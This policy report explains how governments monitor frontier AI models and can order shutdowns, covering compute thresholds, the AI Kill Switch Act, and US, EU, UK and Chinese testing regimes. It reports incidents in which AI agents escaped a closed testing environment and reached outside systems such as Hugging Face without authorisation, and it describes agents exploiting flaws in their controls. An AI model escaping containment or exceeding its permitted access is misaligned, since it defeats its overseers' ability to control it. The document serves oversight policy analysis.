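# How the United States, China and other countries monitor frontier AI and can shut it down

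## What monitoring and shutdown of frontier AI involve

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Familiar examples in 2026 are the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. "Highest capability" is too vague for a statute, so lawmakers identify these models by their training cost, the revenue they earn, or their training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train them.

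Monitoring means everything that lets a state learn what a frontier model can do and is doing, including tests, audits, inspections, logs and incident reports. Shutdown includes slowing a model down, restricting who may use it and suspending it, as well as stopping it outright. By December 2026 several governments had binding rules on monitoring. The United States, home to many of the leading developers, had no federal statute written to let officials order a shutdown, though several bills were pending in Congress.

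### Where a model runs

A model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or "weights". The developer sets these numbers during training, which occupies thousands of specialised chips in a data centre for weeks or months. Running the finished model also takes chips, which load the weights and calculate with them each time someone asks a question.

Most frontier developers keep the weights to themselves and sell access. A person types into an app, or a company's software sends requests through a programming interface (an API). The request goes to a data centre, which may belong to the developer or to a cloud provider such as Microsoft or Amazon, and the answer comes back. When the model works as an agent, additional software lets it run code, open websites and use accounts. Its actions then affect machines whose owners may have no dealings with the developer.

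Each party along this route can stop something different. The developer can refuse new requests or withdraw the model, the cloud provider can cut off computing power, and a customer can cancel the passwords it gave an agent. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that whoever controls the relevant mechanism may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. Disconnecting one chip may stop one task, while cutting power to a data centre stops everything running there.

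Some developers publish their models' parameters, or weights, for download. Anyone with enough hardware can then run a copy that the developer cannot recall. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point argued in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that AI already sits on phones, laptops and data-centre networks, and that somebody would have to find all of it before shutting it down. She is right about published or stolen models, but too pessimistic about a model whose weights have never left its developer's control, because the developer knows where its copies run.

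### Why a state would want to watch a model or stop it

One reason to monitor frontier AI and be able to shut it down is that people might use it to cause harm. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, treats advanced AI as a source of new national security concerns and deals mainly with cyberattacks. Chinese experts have similar concerns. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) examines the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a guidance document that two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) released in September 2025. The framework includes warnings that terrorists could use AI to acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

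The Chinese framework also covers loss of control, when an AI system acts against the instructions of its developer or operator and they cannot readily stop it. Its suggested countermeasures include "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Official Chinese guidance therefore included the idea of an emergency stop before the American bills of 2026.

Even someone who doubts the catastrophic scenarios has a reason to support monitoring, because developers do much of the safety testing of their own models. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the same company is both the creator of the model and its main assessor. A government without its own access relies on what the company chooses to disclose.

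The main argument against shutdown powers is that using them could damage the economy. Gary Barlet of Illumio, another security company, told ITPro that businesses rely on AI so heavily that a sudden stop could disrupt them overnight, and that a switch "triggered too aggressively or without clear standards" could do economic harm. This is a serious objection to a blunt or careless order, but a much weaker one to monitoring, since a government can test a model or read an incident report without interrupting anyone's work. The risk of disruption also gives legislators a reason to prefer measures short of a full stop where those would be enough.

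Much of this was hypothetical until the summer of 2026, when AI agents from several laboratories reached outside systems without authorisation. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that a model had escaped a closed testing environment and gained access to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'* named the model as GPT-5.6 Sol. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed cases of models reaching outside systems. Two members of Congress introduced a shutdown bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated,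 what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trump did not, and two days after Amodei's essay he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax".

### Ability, power and knowledge

The phrase "kill switch" conflates the technical ability to stop a model, the legal power to order a shutdown, and the knowledge needed to decide whether to order one. A state can have any one of these without the others.

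A developer or operator has a shutdown capability if it can in fact slow, restrict, suspend or stop the model, which depends on engineering work done in advance. Some evidence suggests that companies using AI agents have prepared badly. In a survey by the data security software company Kiteworks, cited by ITPro, 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals came from organisations with no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60%. The company has an interest in the finding, and the survey covers ordinary businesses, so it shows little about OpenAI or Anthropic. The finding is still relevant because agents do damage through the accounts and systems that such businesses let them use.

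The power to order a shutdown comes from law. A shutdown order is a binding instruction from a public authority to use the shutdown capability, and it is lawful only if there is a trigger, an event or finding that the law names in advance. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announces the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the technical capability and allow the Department of Homeland Security to order its use. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order on its own machines and that, contrary to a common misreading, no official would have a button in a government building. Officials may also be able to use a law written for another purpose. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and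 Mythos 5.

Knowledge gets the least attention of the three, and it may be the hardest to obtain in an emergency. Feldgoise and colleagues set out what an official would have to find out before issuing an order:

- where the incident is coming from;
- which measure, or combination of measures, would halt it with the least disruption;
- who controls that measure and how to reach them;
- how anyone will verify that it worked.

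If a criminal is using a commercial model through an ordinary account, the questions may be quick to answer, and blocking the account may be enough. But an agent that has left its testing environment without its operator noticing may be active on several networks with different owners before anyone asks the questions.

Legal power to order a shutdown, the practical ability to carry it out, and reliable information about the model do not always occur together. An American developer can withdraw its own model today, but no federal statute gives an official a dedicated power to demand it. A government with such a power could order the publisher of an open-weights model to withdraw it, but this would achieve little because the copies are on other people's computers. Even with both the power and a cooperative developer, a government can act too late or stop the wrong thing if it lacks reliable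 information about what the model is doing. Monitoring and shutdown therefore belong in one regime, because an order depends on facts from tests, logs and incident reports.

### Where the rules stood in December 2026

Laws, bills and promises on AI have different effects, though news coverage often puts them side by side. A bill binds companies only after the legislature passes it and the executive signs it into law. An American executive order directs federal agencies, but it cannot impose duties on private developers without authority from Congress. A company can withdraw from a voluntary accord or miss a deadline under it without breaking the law. Official guidance, such as China's framework, may later become binding standards.

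Most US federal arrangements are voluntary. Under the White House's June order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) were to design a framework through which developers could give the government early access to their models. The order expressly rules out reading this as authority for mandatory licensing. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported the framework's completion in August, but the White House had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, also tests models by agreement with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined later, according to The Decoder's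 *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

On 29 September Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The name reflects a separate order of the same day, which required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. A few days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by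 31 January 2027 (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

As of December 2026, Congress had passed none of its frontier AI bills. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. The FRONTIER Act, a broader oversight bill, was being rewritten. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that the bill's Democratic author, Lori Trahan, might go ahead without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte. In September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track an AI Emergency Button Act, and eight days later a House member introduced a bill with the same name. Any of these bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control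 both chambers and Lieu will be in the House leadership, which improves the prospects of a new version.

California and New York have gone further and passed laws on frontier models (Pillsbury, 2026). The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Congress had not enacted a comprehensive AI law when state and industry representatives debated federal preemption in Washington on 1 December (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

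The table gives the main instrument in each jurisdiction. The Illinois entries remain unconfirmed.

| Jurisdiction | Main instrument | Status in December 2026 | Responsible authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Executive order of 2 June 2026 and its testing framework; White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Order in force for agencies; framework and Accord voluntary; AI Kill Switch Act and FRONTIER Act proposed | Treasury, NSA and CISA (framework); CAISI (testing agreements); Super Intelligence Force |
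| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | In force since 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General |
| New York | RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Department of Financial Services; Attorney General |
| Illinois | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| China | Interim Measures for generative AI services; AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Measures in force since August 2023; Framework is guidance | CAC |
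| European Union | AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force; duties apply since August 2025, Commission enforcement since August 2026 | AI Office of the European Commission |
| United Kingdom | Testing agreements with developers | Voluntary; no frontier AI statute | UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | In force since 22 January 2026 | Ministry of Science and ICT |

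The rules in force vary considerably. Sheehan and Singer found in October 2025 that China's binding AI rules had mainly served to control politically sensitive content, while its warnings about weapons and loss of control were in a non-binding framework. They also expected China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would, so this gap between China's binding rules and its guidance may not last. In the United States, developers' binding duties on frontier safety come from the states, even though the classified testing and the intelligence agencies are federal.

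### The order of the tasks

A state that wants to monitor frontier AI and be able to shut it down must first decide which developers and models to cover. It then needs ways to learn about them: tests before release, audits of developers, records of who uses large amounts of computing power, and a duty to report serious incidents, meaning those grave enough that a law or pledge requires a company to disclose them. It also needs the technical means to stop a model and must settle who may order their use. In the United States, the pending bills bear on who has that authority, as does the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, when officials acted under existing law. China, the European Union and the United Kingdom have their own powers. An incident may cross borders, so a state may also need to warn other governments. Competition between the United States and China affects all these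 choices, because each government has to consider what advantage restricting its own developers would give the other.

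## Deciding which developers and models are covered

Most lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for capability, because more compute has generally produced more capable models. Developers also know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts, since they have to secure the chips, but they learn much of what a model can do only after training it. Some laws add a revenue test to spare small companies. China's rules depend on whether a company offers a service to the public, not on compute or revenue.

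From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions in SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the law's text, which requires officials to consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply, how complex the test for coverage is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. With a test based on training compute, developers can usually tell in advance whether they will be covered, and the test is fairly simple. But outsiders can rarely verify the result, because they do not see the developer's records of chip use.

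### The thresholds in each jurisdiction

The European Union has the lowest compute threshold. Under Article 51 of its AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) in total. The developer must notify the European Commission, but may argue that its model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users.

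California, New York and Illinois set the threshold ten times higher, at more than 10^26 operations. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model and intends to use that much computation on it. If the company and its affiliates also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer". The revenue can come from any business, so Google's advertising income counts. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a model and must report serious incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and describe their assessments of catastrophic risk.

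The two states' rules match partly because lawmakers backed away from earlier versions. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that amendments to SB 53, made in response to opponents, had raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed models below the compute threshold. New York's original RAISE Act had no revenue test and instead applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. An amendment replaced that test with California's revenue figure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

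Illinois has enacted the same two figures in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It requires large developers to file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027 and to publish a safety framework from 1 January 2028. The three states' laws also apply to companies based elsewhere. New York's amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, with an exception for academic research at the state's accredited universities.

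South Korea also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but a model must meet two further conditions. Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* says the system must be state of the art and have the potential for widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. The threshold is the total number of operations used in training, as Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) says. Eichen's paper and the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* mistakenly describe it as operations "per second", which would measure a computer's speed.

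*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported in January that Korean officials called their safety duties for frontier AI a world first. The claim is doubtful because the EU's duties already applied. Korea's detailed notice on how developers should fulfil the safety duty was still a draft in August 2026, when the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, submitted comments asking the ministry to postpone it.

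China's Interim Measures for generative AI services apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or similar content to the public in mainland China. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also go through filing, China's procedure for assessing and registering public AI services. The measures exclude companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. They can therefore cover a small chatbot but not a far more powerful research model. This scope suits a law concerned mainly with the content the public sees, but it makes the law poorly suited to identifying the most dangerous models.

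No U.S. federal statute sets a threshold. The executive order of June 2026 left the director of the NSA to set the compute threshold for its voluntary framework, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Two bills propose their own tests. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Act* (2026) would create a tier of "very large" frontier developers, and the AI Kill Switch Act would combine $100 million of compute with $500 million of revenue. The United Kingdom has no statutory test.

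### Two models under every regime

A common rule of thumb makes it possible to estimate where a model falls:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For each token in the training data, the chips perform about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to calculate the model's prediction. They perform about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token, so only the active ones are counted when estimating the number of operations.

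Suppose that Model A has 100 billion active parameters and that its developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^11 × (3 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

If each chip manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the training takes 4.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or 12.5 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, that costs about $31 million. Model B uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which on the same assumptions takes about 139 million chip-hours and costs about $347 million.

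For the comparison, we assume that the developer sells both models to the public in every jurisdiction and earned more than $500 million from each last year.

| Regime | Model A: 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, $31 million | Model B: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $347 million |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
| California, New York and Illinois | Below the threshold | Frontier model from a large frontier developer |
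| South Korea | Below the threshold | Covered if it is also state of the art and could have widespread effects |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Below the threshold | Covered |
| China | Covered as a public service | Covered as a public service |
| US federal framework (voluntary) | Depends on the NSA director's definition | Depends on the NSA director's definition |
| United Kingdom | No statutory test | No statutory test |

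Whether a model crosses the Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold depends on the price of a chip-hour, though the margin is wide for these two models. Model A would cross the threshold only if a chip-hour cost more than $8, and Model B would fall below it only if a chip-hour cost less than 72 cents. The price matters more for a model trained with exactly 10^26 FLOP, which costs about $174 million at $2.50 per chip-hour but less than $100 million if the price falls below $1.44. At $2.50, the bill's threshold corresponds to about 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which lies between the European and American state thresholds.

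As computing gets cheaper, a threshold set in dollars corresponds to more FLOP, while a threshold set in FLOP stays fixed and more developers pass it. Crowell & Moring reported that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 FLOP, but that analysts projected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If those projections are right, the state laws will eventually cover many models that are no longer near the frontier. South Korea's state-of-the-art condition would let older models drop out, but it would also make it harder to judge which ones still qualify.

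### What the tests miss

Leaving out models that a developer uses only internally creates a serious gap, because a model can cause harm before anyone outside the company has access to it, as the Hugging Face incident showed. The American state laws handle this better than most. They define a frontier developer by the models it trains, whether or not it releases them. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

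Elsewhere, developers can more easily keep an internal model outside the rules. A recital to the EU AI Act excludes purely internal uses that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. South Korea defines a developer, as Eichen describes it, as an entity that "develops and provides" AI, which appears to leave out models that a company does not provide to anyone. China's Interim Measures expressly exclude internal use.

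The state laws define deployment as making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which plainly includes publishing its weights. The original developer therefore has duties when it releases an open-weight model, but it then loses control of the model, and someone else may remove the safeguards. Under California's law, that person is not a frontier developer unless they used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations of their own. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's definition likewise excludes companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them.

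South Korea is stricter about modification. A company that substantially changes a high-performance model may become responsible for it. Eichen's examples of such changes include fine-tuning that alters the model's risks and modifications that expand its use. China's rules apply to whoever uses a downloaded model to run a service for the public. Neither country's rules do much about an individual who runs a modified copy in private.

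Small models can be highly capable and still fall below a compute threshold. Developers can make such models through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The original version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled versions of frontier models if their compute cost more than $5 million, as A&O Shearman noted. On the assumptions used for Models A and B, that is about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, well below even the EU's threshold. The final law has no such clause. This is a loss, because the clause took account of the capabilities a small model can gain from a larger one, which a count of the small model's own training compute can miss.

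California's legislators included a finding in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation. But they removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definitions by regulation, according to the Assembly committee. The Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which the legislature must then pass. The European Commission can act sooner because it can designate individual models below 10^25 FLOP.

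The three state laws also count compute used after the main training run for reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and other material modifications. In reinforcement learning, developers improve a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding successful attempts. To bring Model A to 10^26 FLOP through such post-training work, its developer would have to use a further 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than four times the compute of the original run.

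None of the compute thresholds includes the computation a model uses to answer questions or carry out tasks for customers. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. If Model A handles a trillion tokens a day, it uses about 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, four times as much as its training. Some of that computation can make the model more capable in practice, by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies on one problem. The developer could use ten times as much computation to run the model without the model crossing any legal threshold.

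### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The federal shutdown bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), uses figures similar to those in the state laws, but its definitions work differently. Congressman Ted Lieu's office published a print of the bill dated 13 July. Lieu introduced the bill on 23 July, and House records list it as H.R. 9917.

The print defines "covered technology" as an AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at the prevailing US cloud price. The Secretary of Homeland Security would determine that price, so a developer with its own data centres could not rely on its lower internal costs. "Developed" may be a wider term than "trained", but the definition does not specify whether it includes compute used for experiments and abandoned training runs.

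A company is a "covered entity" only if it meets all of these conditions:

- it operates the covered technology, or a system that incorporates it;
- it makes the technology available to third parties through a programmatic interface, a hosted service or a similar mechanism;
- together with its affiliates, it derived at least $500 million in gross revenue "from such technology" in the preceding calendar year.

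The bill does not require a company to have trained the model, so it could cover a cloud provider that earns enough from selling access to another developer's model. The state laws would not cover that provider. An interviewee told TechTarget that few companies would reach the revenue threshold, which should ease fears that the bill would cover everyday users of AI. That is probably right about ordinary businesses, but the threshold could also exclude companies that develop very powerful models.

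Suppose that the bill became law and a developer released Model B in March 2027. If "such technology" means Model B itself, the relevant revenue is what the model earned in 2026, which is nothing. Model B would not make the developer a covered entity until January 2028 at the earliest, however much the model earned in 2027. By then the developer might have replaced it. Officials would therefore have the least authority over Model B in the months after its release, when they had little experience of how it behaved.

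The bill can also be read more broadly. An established company might already qualify as a covered entity through an older model, and the duty to maintain a shutdown capability applies to "a covered technology of such covered entity". That wording could also cover the company's new models, perhaps even one it uses only internally. This reading fits the bill's purpose better, but a company that wanted to avoid an order could reasonably argue for the narrower one. Counting total revenue, as the states do, would remove most of the doubt for established companies.

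A laboratory with no earlier product would not be covered under either reading because it would have no revenue from AI, even if it had raised billions of dollars from investors and spent far more than $100 million training a model. If it kept the model internal, it would also fail to meet the third-party access condition. A developer that published its weights for free download might also not be covered, since a download is not clearly a mechanism similar to a hosted service and may bring in no revenue.

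The Secretary could close many of these gaps without new legislation. Acting through the director of CISA, the Secretary would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards. The factors to consider include national security, the technology's capabilities and how its developer makes the weights available, which suggests that the drafters had open models in mind. They also include the burden on small businesses, so a later Secretary could use the same power to narrow the bill's coverage.

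The one fixed limit on the rulemaking is an exemption for entities that operate a model, or make it available, only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The exemption would protect a university laboratory, but the print does not define "non-commercial". A company that used a powerful model solely for its own research might claim the exemption, and if a court agreed, the Secretary could not cover that company by changing the definitions.

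## Testing models before release

Developers and governments run several kinds of tests on a model before release. A capability test measures what the model can do at its best, such as whether it can break into a simulated company network. A safeguard test measures how reliably it refuses requests it should refuse. Testers may also watch what an agent does without instructions, such as whether it stays inside the systems it has permission to use.

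A good result on one of these tests is only weak evidence that a model will do well on the others. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents may still contain the relevant knowledge, which anyone who gets past the refusals can use. Governments differ in which tests they rely on and in whether developers have to take part.

### The American framework of June 2026

Trump called off a first signing of his executive order on frontier AI because he did not want the federal government to slow innovation, CBS News reported. The version he signed on 2 June gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework around it. Under the White House order, a developer that takes part would go through these steps:

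1. The developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using the classified test.
2. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access to it for up to 30 days, on agreed terms for confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who receive the model early so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.
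4. The developer releases the model to everyone else when it chooses.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as the period before public release. The public may therefore wait longer. The 30 days are a maximum, and the order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer two days' access and still comply with its text.

The early release to partners follows Anthropic's example. In April the company gave its Mythos model to selected organisations first so that they could repair their defences before attackers had anything similar, CBS News reported. This makes sense for software vulnerabilities, which defenders can patch once they are found. It would do much less against a model that helped people make a pathogen, because hospitals could not protect their patients against that pathogen within 30 days. The order's test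 also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model with alarming biological knowledge but mediocre hacking skills would not qualify as a covered frontier model.

Secrecy is the framework's most disputed feature. According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the criteria because they are classified, and the public had no chance to comment on them. It adds that foreign developers may hesitate to give a model to an American signals intelligence agency. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. She proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the models, while cleared agencies still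 make the final decision.

The administration has withheld both the test questions and the rules of the process, such as how long a review lasts or what happens after a bad result. Officials have a reason to keep the questions secret, since a developer that knew them could train its model to do badly on them, but that reason does not apply to the rules. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

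### What happens if a developer declines

The order creates no penalty for a company that refuses testing. When the administration finished the framework in August, it had not disclosed any failure thresholds or said whether refusal would have consequences, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI OVERSIGHT*. The order also gives no official the power to delay a launch if a company takes part and gets a worrying result.

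Ropes & Gray expects companies to face other pressure to take part. If most large developers participate, courts and customers may treat participation as the normal standard of care, and a company that stays out may suffer for it. The risk to its reputation is smaller than it seems, because neither the companies nor the government must reveal who took part, as CBS News noted, so a company can decline without the public finding out. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model only because the chief executive, Sam Altman, said so.

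Pressure from officials is more plausible. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models. A developer deciding whether to cooperate has to consider that the government has such powers, whatever the voluntary framework says about licences.

### CAISI's tests

The Biden administration founded the Commerce Department's testing centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though CAISI is still the more familiar abbreviation.

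CAISI's five partners are the largest American frontier developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Testing these versions shows what a criminal could do after getting past a model's refusals, or after stealing its weights and removing the refusals. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings and further tests after release.

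CAISI covers a broader range of subjects than the June order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). He also asked for work on "malign foreign influence" through adversaries' AI systems, but did not list loss of control.

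The centre is small for this job. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, and has no permanent head, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. One director served for only a few days in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information.

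The Associated Press spoke to critics who fear that officials could now alter or mute findings to suit the industry, and to others who think that closeness to the president might bring the centre more money and influence. While the results stay secret, outsiders cannot check whether the critics are right. No statute establishes the centre, so a later administration could close it without asking Congress.

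Government testers look at a model shortly before launch, which may be too late if an agent causes harm during development. OpenAI's model reached Hugging Face while the company was still testing it. In October NIST, the NSA and CISA responded with ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate agents. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), one of them is to complete a structured risk assessment before each training run, evaluation or deployment, and to proceed only when the company's leadership is satisfied. The agencies tell companies to expect agents to often find and exploit mistakes in the controls around them. This guidance brings loss of control into federal policy, though no official checks whether a company follows it.

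Binding state laws leave testing to the developer. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model helps with biological or chemical weapons, carries out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. The state does not run tests or set a pass mark. A company can therefore satisfy the law with a weak test if it describes the test honestly and follows its own framework.

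### The British tests

UK AISI also depends on agreements, so no developer has to submit a model or wait for a result. The institute tests for cyber, chemical and biological risks, studies how easily users can defeat safeguards, and examines whether models could escape human control.

AISI's best-known test in 2026 simulated an attack on a company's computer network. AISI divided the attack into 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours for all of them. A model succeeded only if it completed every step. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in three. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, cites these figures as evidence that dangerous cyber skills are no longer confined to one model.

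The figures support him on that point, but they cannot show which model is better. With only ten attempts, a 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's true success rate runs from about 3% to 56%, and the interval for Mythos Preview from about 7% to 65%. The difference of one success could easily be chance. The low rates should not reassure anyone either, because an attacker can try again. If a model succeeds in 20% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten is:

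1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

The simulation was also easier than many real targets because no defenders were watching for an intruder. AISI had shown that a model could carry out a long attack on a poorly defended network, which is useful for a government to know before release. But Britain has no rule about what should follow from such a result, so the developer decides whether to delay, add safeguards or launch as planned.

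### The European Union's duties and evaluation power

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models that pose systemic risk to run state-of-the-art evaluations, including adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that they will reach it, so the AI Office may learn about a model during training.

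The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and find its own way to prove that it does.

The safety chapter names four risks that signatories must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. A signatory first writes down how much of each risk it will accept. It then tests the model, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and holds the model back or adds safeguards if it is not. It generally must also bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions such as for a model similar to one already shown to be safe. The signatory sends the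 results to the AI Office in a Model Report, normally by the day of release.

The company therefore sets its own limits and runs most of the tests, much as in California. The EU adds a regulator that can examine the evidence and run its own tests. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model if the developer's documents do not establish compliance, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses access. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

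A developer may release a model without the AI Office's approval, and officials have no time to read the Model Report beforehand if it arrives on the day of release. The office's power to evaluate models will matter more for those already on the market. Unlike CAISI and UK AISI, however, the AI Office can compel a company to hand over a model.

### China's filing procedure

China comes closest to requiring approval before launch, since in practice most general chatbots fall under the filing requirement in Article 17 of the Interim Measures. The procedure usually runs as follows:

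1. The company tests its service against the national standard, or hires an assessor to do so, and writes a report.
2. It submits the report to the provincial office of the CAC, together with its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and its rules for labelling data.
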